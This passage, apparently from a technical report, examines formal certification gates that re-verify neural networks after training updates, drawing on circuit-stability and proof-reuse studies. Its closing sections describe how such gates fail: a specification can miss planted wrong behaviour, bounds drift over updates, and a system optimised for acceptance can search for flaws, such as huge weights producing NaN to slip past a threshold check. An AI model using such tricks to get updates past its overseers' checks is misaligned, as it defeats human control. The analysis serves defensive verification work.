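How often a gate would need a new interpretation depends on how often training changes a network's mechanism. Early evidence was encouraging. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the pretraining of Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. One task was to complete a sentence about two people with the name of the one who receives something. In the smallest model they examined in detail, the attention head that copied the right name stopped doing so partway through training, but other heads took over and the model did the task as well as before. The overall algorithm stayed much the same in every model they tested, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

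How the circuit is written down therefore matters for a bound program. A program that relies on head 6 of layer 4 to copy the name would return a useless bound once that head's function changed. If Q instead covered any head that copies names, and C received a hint specifying which head to check, the same program could still work after another head took over the copying.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) examines fine-tuning, which Tigges and colleagues did not study. The models had to remember which of seven boxes contained which object. In the base model, Llama-7B, a circuit of 72 attention heads matched the whole model's accuracy. Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions, with all other heads set to their average activations.

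| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy of the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The old circuit survived in all three models and improved in two of them. But when Prakash and colleagues searched from scratch for circuits in the two arithmetic models, each circuit they found had 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. A proof based on the old circuit would have to treat the additional heads, about a hundred, as remainder and assume worst-case behavior for them.

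Llama-7B could already do this task fairly well. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead studies mathematical tasks that the models did badly before fine-tuning. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, for example, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 18% to 79%. Most of a circuit's components stayed the same, but the connections between them changed at two to three times the components' rate, and new circuits formed. The changes became smaller as training went on. A gate might therefore keep its interpretation when an update improves an existing skill but need a new interpretation when the system learns a new skill, which is when people would most want a certificate.

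The training method may also affect how much of a circuit survives an update. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained a three-billion-parameter language model to answer science questions. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, the new circuit contained 52% of the attention heads from the old one. After further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, it contained 68%. Yet the model's outputs were further from the original model's after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, so a gate cannot use a small change in outputs as proof that the mechanism is intact.

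These percentages are weaker evidence of continuity than they seem, because the circuits were so large. The original circuit contained 297 heads, just over half of the model's total. The circuit after supervised fine-tuning contained 46% of all heads, so a random selection of the same size would include, on average, 46% of the original circuit. The observed 52% is barely higher. For reinforcement learning, the overlap expected by chance is 51%, so the observed 68% is more convincing. The study also covers only one model. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) recommends a stricter comparison, which counts a difference between the original and fine-tuned models only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the same fine-tuning.

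### The same circuit can behave differently

An update may change the property people care about even if the circuit survives. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied language models that give up a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, such as "I think the answer is B". In three models, patching eight attention heads to their values without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of these switches, while patching eight random heads reversed at most 8%. The heads were already in place before the models learned to act as assistants. When Gupta and colleagues copied the query and output weights of such heads from before this training into the trained assistants, the assistants gave in to hints about as often as they had without the copied weights.

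The behaviour still changed considerably with training. A base Llama model followed hints in plain text, but rarely answered correctly in the chat format that assistants use. Fine-tuning it on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained such a hint, made it follow hints in chat format as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples did. In two families of models, a final stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons.

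A gate that only checked that the same heads were still present would have missed all of this. C has to run on all the new weights, because other layers can change when and how strongly a circuit acts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives another reason to rerun C after even a small update. Current fine-tuning seems to make mostly shallow changes to existing circuits, which suggests that a little more fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

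These studies measured how well circuits work on samples of inputs and did not compute correspondence bounds. Their results therefore indicate how often a gate might need a new interpretation, but not how tight its bounds would be.

### Reusing proofs without a circuit

General-purpose verifiers can also save work after an update, without anyone interpreting the network. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) presents FANC, a tool that stores regions of activations at a middle layer. The verifier has already proved that the rest of the network gives the right label for every point in each region. After an update, FANC adjusts the regions to the new weights and runs the verifier only up to that layer. If the new activations all fall inside an adjusted region, the proof is complete.

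The following year, *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduced IVAN, which reuses the case splits from the original network's branch-and-bound run. In the three-unit network, an ordinary verifier might first try the whole range of x, fail, and then split it at zero. After an update, IVAN would start with the two halves. It also drops splits that helped little the first time and favours those that helped most. A bad choice of splits can only slow the verifier down, because it still has to prove every case for the new weights.

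| Tool | Updates tested | Typical speed-up | Best speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANC | storing weights with fewer digits | 1.55 times | 4.1 times |
| FANC | removing 10% to 90% of the weights | 1.48 times | 2.8 times |
| IVAN, image classifiers | mainly storing weights with fewer digits | 2.4 times | 43 times |
| IVAN, ACAS Xu | changed weights, same layout | 3.8 times | – |

IVAN's best result was on a problem that took 75.5 seconds from scratch and 1.7 seconds with reuse, because the number of cases in the tree fell from 345 to 28. On easy problems, IVAN was slightly slower than starting again. These speed-ups are much smaller than the factor of four million for the largest-number task, but that factor is relative to brute force, while the tools improve on verifiers that are already efficient. The tools also work on any network with a suitable layout and need no human insight.

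Most of the updates in these tests compressed a network that was meant to keep behaving as before, which is easier to re-certify than a network that learns something new. The largest network in the IVAN study had about 9,500 neurons, and the image properties were all local. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* considers the harder case of a car's vision network that developers keep fine-tuning as new examples come up, so both the weights and the set of inputs the proof must cover can change.

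Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that reuse can even slow verification down when a verifier indiscriminately reuses stored regions across many properties of one network. Their tool, FastCert, spreads the regions across layers and skips them where they are unlikely to help, which made it 1.3 times as fast on average as an earlier reuse method.

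#### Proofs about the change itself

For some updates, the verifier doesn't have to run at all. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues prove that the old case splits still settle a property if the last layer's weights move by no more than a certain distance. This distance is the margin of the old proof divided by the largest possible size of the activations entering that layer (and by a constant that depends on the property). In the three-unit network, the margin is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3. One of a and b is always zero, so the size of the activations, the square root of the sum of their squares, is at most √2. The output weights can therefore move by

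0.3 ÷ √2 ≈ 0.21

in any direction. The first update in the table of four moved them by 0.15, so a gate could accept it without running C. The second moved them by about 1, and only a rerun showed that it was safe.

Differential verification bounds the difference between the old and new networks directly. It joins them so that they share an input, much as the siamese encoding joins a network and its circuit. For the first update, the difference is

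0.1a − 0.05b + 0.1c,

which never exceeds 0.2. Since the old output is at most 1.2, the new one is at most 1.4. This works well when an update is small, because most of the two calculations cancels out. When an update is large, the bound on the difference may be looser than a fresh bound on the new network.

### How a circuit-based gate can fail

#### Behaviour outside the specification

Suppose an update to the three-unit network sets p to 1, q to −1 and r to 0.2. C returns 1.2 and the gate accepts the update. But the network no longer computes an absolute value. At x = −1, it used to output 1 and now outputs −1. The specification only set an upper limit on y, so the certificate is valid and the gate does not detect the change.

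On the largest-number task, a gate with a threshold of 90% could accept a network that is wrong on up to 1.7 million sequences. An attacker could use an update to make the network wrong on any one sequence they chose, and its accuracy would barely fall. New behaviour can also appear without an attacker, as it did when 200 harmless examples made a model yield to hints. Adding properties to the specification helps only with behaviour that someone thought of in advance.

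#### Drift over many updates

A rerun certifies the new weights without relying on the previous certificate, so the thousandth accepted version meets the same threshold as the first. Proofs about the difference between versions lack this advantage because the differences add up. If each update to the three-unit network could raise the output by 0.02, 15 updates could use up the margin of 0.3, and the gate would then have to certify the network from scratch.

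Behavior that the specification doesn't cover can still drift over successive updates, and the certified property can weaken until its bound reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 90%, a network whose bound starts at 95% can lose five points over a series of updates without any being rejected. Raising the threshold whenever the gate accepts a better bound could prevent this, but the gate would then also reject good updates whose bounds happened to be looser.

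Small probabilities of error can add up too. If C uses the random check of matrix products and each run has a one-in-a-million chance of passing a wrong table, the gate could accept up to one wrong table, on average, in a million updates. Running the check twice with independent random numbers lowers the total risk over those updates to about one in a million. A mistake in Q is more serious, because it affects every update and repeating the run would not reveal it.

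#### Changes of architecture

Q covers every choice of weights for one design. The sequence length and vocabulary size can change because they are variables in the argument, and Gross and colleagues reused their programs when they changed both. Adding an MLP block would invalidate the cubic proof, which requires softmax to be the only nonlinear step. IVAN has a similar limit, since its case splits refer to particular ReLUs that the new network must also contain.

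A prover can sometimes reuse an old proof after a block is added to the network. If the prover can show that the new block never changes the gap between two logits by more than some δ, the block can be treated as part of the remainder, and the proof only requires the network's lead to be larger by δ. A useful block will usually change the gap too much for this to work, and the new design then needs its own proof.

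#### Pressure towards what the gate can prove

A system optimised to get its updates accepted will learn to propose networks that C handles well. This is desirable to some extent. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains a model's weights so that the circuit for a chosen behaviour becomes smaller. With frozen weights, the same search found larger circuits in 29 of 32 cases, by an average factor of 7.4. Circuits found after ordinary fine-tuning were also 4.7 times as large as the condensed ones. Smaller circuits give a prover fewer interactions to handle, though they don't guarantee tighter bounds.

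A system that chooses the version with the highest bound can choose a less accurate one. Suppose one version is 99.9% accurate with a bound of 95%, and another is 97% accurate with a bound of 96%. The system would choose the second, which makes thirty times as many mistakes. It can avoid this particular problem by using the bound only as a threshold and choosing the version with the best test results among those that pass.

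Repeated proposals also amount to a search for errors in the gate. Gross and colleagues assume that the bound is a finite number, which is reasonable for networks that nobody trained to exploit the program. But an update with enormous weights could make the calculation overflow and return NaN, "not a number". In standard floating-point arithmetic, NaN is not less than, greater than or equal to any value, so a gate that rejects bounds below 90% would let the update through, while one that accepts only bounds of at least 90% would reject it.
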